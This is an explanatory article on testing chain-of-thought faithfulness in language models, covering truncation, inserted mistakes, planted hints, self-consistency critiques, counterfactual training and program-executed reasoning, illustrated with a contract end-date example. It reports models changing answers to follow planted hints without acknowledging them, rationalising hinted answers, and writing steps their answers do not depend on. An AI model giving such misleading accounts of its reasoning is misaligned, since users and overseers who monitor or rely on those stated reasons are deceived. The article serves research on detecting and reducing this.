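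The table shows four of the tasks. Each score is between 0 and 1 and is roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or changed the chain.

| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy gain from chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
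| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model relied on its steps for algebra but hardly at all for school science. The LogiQA result shows that a model can depend on its steps without getting more answers right.

Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact wording probably did not carry hidden information. In the contract example, the tester could replace "15 September 2023" with "the middle of September 2023", and the answer should still be "no".

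Their closest task to date arithmetic was adding between 2 and 16 numbers, and for this they only compared the answers with and without a chain of thought. Models changed their answers less often when they were larger or the sums were easier, presumably because they could already do the addition without writing it out. On seven of the eight main tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters also changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* points out that this pattern came from a single family of proprietary models. If it holds for dates, a strong model may write correct steps for the 30-month contract without needing them.

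The closest result on questions about time is the earlier one on anachronisms, where a small model kept nearly all its correct answers after Cox and colleagues replaced its reasoning with dots. But those questions require recalling and comparing dates without any calculation, so the result is weak evidence about the contract.

### Planting a hint

Another test changes the prompt rather than the chain. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the design. The tester adds a hint, such as a suggested answer or solved examples in which the answer is always "(A)". If the hint changes the model's answer and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning counts as unfaithful.

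In the contract example, the user could add "I think it was still in force." If the answer then changes to "yes", faithful reasoning would mention the user's opinion. If the reasoning instead gives an end date of 15 November, a reader would take it for an ordinary arithmetic error.

Yanda Chen and colleagues used the same kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Zaman and Srivastava repeated it in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) on three small models and three question sets, including the yes/no questions of StrategyQA. Their three hints were the opinion of a Stanford professor, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every combination, the test classed at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful.

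That figure may be too high. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions the researchers found by hand. Reasoning models also tend to write more, and in a larger experiment they usually mentioned the hint somewhere. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge it at all. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgments.

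Zaman and Srivastava also object to the test itself, because a chain that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false. No short text can list everything that influenced an answer. When they replaced such chains with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60% for one model. The chains had therefore influenced those answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

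They then measured a hint's direct effect on the answer separately from its effect through the reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the effect through the reasoning, they left the hint out of the prompt and inserted the reasoning the model had written with it. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the inserted reasoning made the hinted answer more likely for all three models on all three sets of questions. In the contract example, the user's opinion would have led the model to write a later end date, which would have led to the "yes".

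None of these hint experiments used questions about time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) comes closer. In its task, a model has to decide whether to call a tool, and the right decision depends on timestamps. Qwen3 models used words such as "time", "date" or "hour" in fewer than 15% of their reasoning traces. Some responses contradicted the reasoning before them, for example when a model decided to call a tool but then answered without calling it. The missing words alone don't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful, because a model that never mentions the time may have ignored it.

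### A test for one date question

A chain for the contract might add two years first, reaching 15 March 2023, and then six months. To test it, delete everything after "15 March 2023", change that year to 2024 and let the model continue. There are four likely outcomes:

- **The answer follows.** The model writes 15 September 2024 and answers "yes".
- **The model corrects the mistake openly.** It notes that two years after 2021 is 2023, and answers "no". The reasoning still matches the answer.
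- **The model corrects it silently.** It writes 15 September 2023 without comment and answers "no". The changed step had no effect.
- **The answer contradicts the steps.** The model writes 15 September 2024 and still answers "no".

A score that counts only changed answers would not distinguish between the last three, so the tester also has to read the rest of the chain.

Now suppose the question is about 1 October 2033. The contract ended long before then whether the chain gives 2023 or 2024, so the answer should be "no" both times. A model that follows every step gives the same answers as one that ignores them all. A change can affect the answer only if it moves the end date past the date in the question, which here would take an error of eleven years. The model is much more likely to detect an error that large.

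The remedy is to ask about a date between the correct result and the changed one, such as 1 October 2023. The date should be at least a few days from both, so that the answer doesn't depend on whether the end date counts.

Yes/no answers also make it hard to tell whether the model followed an altered step or just guessed because the step was strange. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) separates the two by making changes that have a known target answer and checking whether the model switches to that answer. This works well for "When did the contract end?", because a guessing model is unlikely to give 15 September 2024. But a yes/no question has only one other answer, so a model that switches by guessing also gives the target.

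The test therefore needs controls. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a design that changes one value in a problem, recalculates the right answer, and adds a placebo edit that doesn't change the meaning. A date question allows one more control, an equally large change in the opposite direction. The table shows how often three imaginary models would answer "yes" to the contract question.

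| Step given to the model | Follows its steps | Ignores its steps | Guesses after any edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2023, reworded | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Changed to 15 March 2022 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Changed to 15 March 2024 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The measure is the difference between the 2024 and 2022 rows, which is 100 points for the model that follows its steps and zero for the other two. Half the questions should use the opposite wording ("Had the contract ended by 1 October 2023?"), in case later years make the model answer "yes" more often. The test also needs many different contracts. With 20 contracts, a model that guesses would still appear to follow the change in 15 or more about 2% of the time.

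The test also needs a rule for scoring unclear answers. In the design with the placebo, the researchers counted them as failures to follow the change, and the paper's main effect was larger under that rule than when they treated those answers as missing.

A positive result shows that the date in the chain affected the answer, but not why the model wrote that date. When Arcuschin and colleagues asked about *Puratchikkaaran*, for instance, Claude may have written a particular release date because it already leaned towards "yes", and then answered "yes" because of that date.

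### Do such tests measure anything inside the model?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency, not whether the stated steps produced the answer, because they compare one output with another. A faithful model should be consistent, but a consistent model may still produce its answers and explanations by different internal processes.

They ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, and the results disagreed widely. On one task, about whether one sentence follows from another, 1% of LLaMA-2-7B's chains counted as faithful under the hint test and 58% under the inserted-mistake test. GPT-2, a much older model, passed the hint test every time on that task and failed the inserted-mistake test every time, because it hardly reacted to anything the researchers changed. A model that answered "no" to every question about the contract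 would get the same two results. The tests are designed to detect different failures, so some disagreement is expected, but a single "faithfulness score" means little unless the test is named.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If "30 months" contributed a great deal to the explanation but hardly at all to the answer "no", the score would be low. They call this a measure of consistency rather than faithfulness, because nobody knows how similar the two patterns must be for an explanation to be faithful.

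Newer work also examines the model's internal features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a method that finds features active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons, removes them, and checks whether the direct answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* applies an internal test and a behavioural test to the same questions, which makes it possible to measure the behavioural test's error.

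The behavioural test is still useful to someone checking one answer about a contract. If the model's answer reliably follows the end date written in its steps, correcting that date will correct the answer, whatever else happens inside the model.

### Is unfaithfulness overstated?

In *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that most experiments check only whether the answer depends on the chain alone, and that this is a poor measure of faithfulness. On an easy question, the model may know the answer at once and then write an accurate account of why it is right. The chain would then be faithful even though the answer didn't depend on it. Conversely, an answer could depend entirely on a chain that is unfaithful because it carries a hidden message.

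He also objects to tests that insert mistakes into a model's reasoning. He imagines a machine that takes over a woman's voice, makes her say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and releases her just before she names the language of Paris. If she says "French", she contradicts the words she was made to say, and the experimenter calls her unfaithful. The same problem arises if a tester makes a model write that the Second World War ended in 1955 and then asks whether it was over by 1950. The model would be called unfaithful for truthfully answering "yes", because the inserted date implies "no".

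This is a good reason to use invented contracts, for which a model has no remembered end date. Using them doesn't remove the difficulty completely, because the model can still recalculate the date from the prompt.

He argues more broadly that other explanations have the same faults. When people explain their decisions, they leave out many of the factors behind them. Researchers who alter a component inside a model often find that later components compensate, but they don't conclude that studying components is useless. A chain of thought at least has the advantage of being written in plain language.

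A commenter called Reed corrected nostalgebraist's account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment. Reed pointed out that the model's reasoning changed to support the hinted answer, whereas nostalgebraist had written that the reasoning stayed roughly constant while the answers changed. For example, when the user suggested that "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was not a sensible sentence, the model answered that it wasn't, because the phrase is uncommon in football. nostalgebraist accepted the correction but found the behaviour unsurprising, because people argue this way all the time.

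That may be true, but it does little to help someone who relies on the reasoning. A false reason is worse than an omitted influence because a reader may act on it. People do rely on such reasoning. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

How much the faults matter depends on how the chain is used. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports experiments suggesting that chains may contain enough information for developers to monitor their models, even if they leave some things out. Someone checking a date needs even less information, because the date is right or wrong regardless of why the model wrote it.

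### Can training make reasoning more faithful?

nostalgebraist wondered whether models would reveal what influenced them if users simply asked. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that asking helps somewhat and training helps much more. Their method works with pairs of prompts, one with a hint and one without:

1. The model answers both prompts, with reasoning.
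2. A second model reads the reasoning from the hinted prompt and predicts the answer to the other one.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful and becomes a good example for training.
4. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to admit the influence of the hint, and the original becomes a bad example.

All the questions have two possible answers. This is an advantage here because the model can only agree or disagree with a hint, not switch to a third option for unknown reasons.

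Before training, the second model detected 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. For a large Qwen3 model, the best prompt described the test, but its combined score for detections and false alarms was 25 points lower than the score after training.

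Training doesn't stop the model from following hints. In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's doughnut was wrong and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model writes that it would have said "yes" but will adopt the user's view, and answers "no". A model trained this way might also state that it called the contract active because the user thought so. The answer would still be wrong, but the reader would know to distrust it.

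The gains were much smaller without planted hints. Hase and Potts also tested pairs of related questions, some of them reversed (asking for the "least" instead of the "most"), which resemble opposite questions about dates. Predictions improved by about 2 points, but not at all on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge. The training also helped less with hints against an answer, where the combined score rose from 53% to 57%, than with hints in favour of one, where it rose from 34% to 72%. So there is little reason yet to expect such training to prevent invented release dates.

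### What running the steps guarantees

One can ensure that the stated steps produce the answer by having a program carry them out. Lyu and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 in which the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. Similarly, in *Logic-LM* (2023), a model translates a logic problem into symbols and a solver works out the result. The paper describes this reasoning as faithful as long as the translation is correct.

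In the contract example, the guarantee covers only how the program gets from its inputs to its output, so it doesn't rule out a wrongly copied start date. It also doesn't cover why the model wrote the program as it did. A model that was already likely to answer "no" could choose inputs that produce that answer, or write a program that returns "no" without calculating anything. If the model reads the result and then writes the final answer itself, it can still contradict the program.

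Separate prompts offer similar but weaker protection. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that inserting a mistake changed models' answers most often when they had answered the parts of a question in separate contexts. If the last prompt contains only a contract's end date, 15 September 2023, and a question about 1 October, the model can't go back to the start date and silently recalculate. It can still ignore the end date, but a tester can detect this by changing one year in the short prompt.
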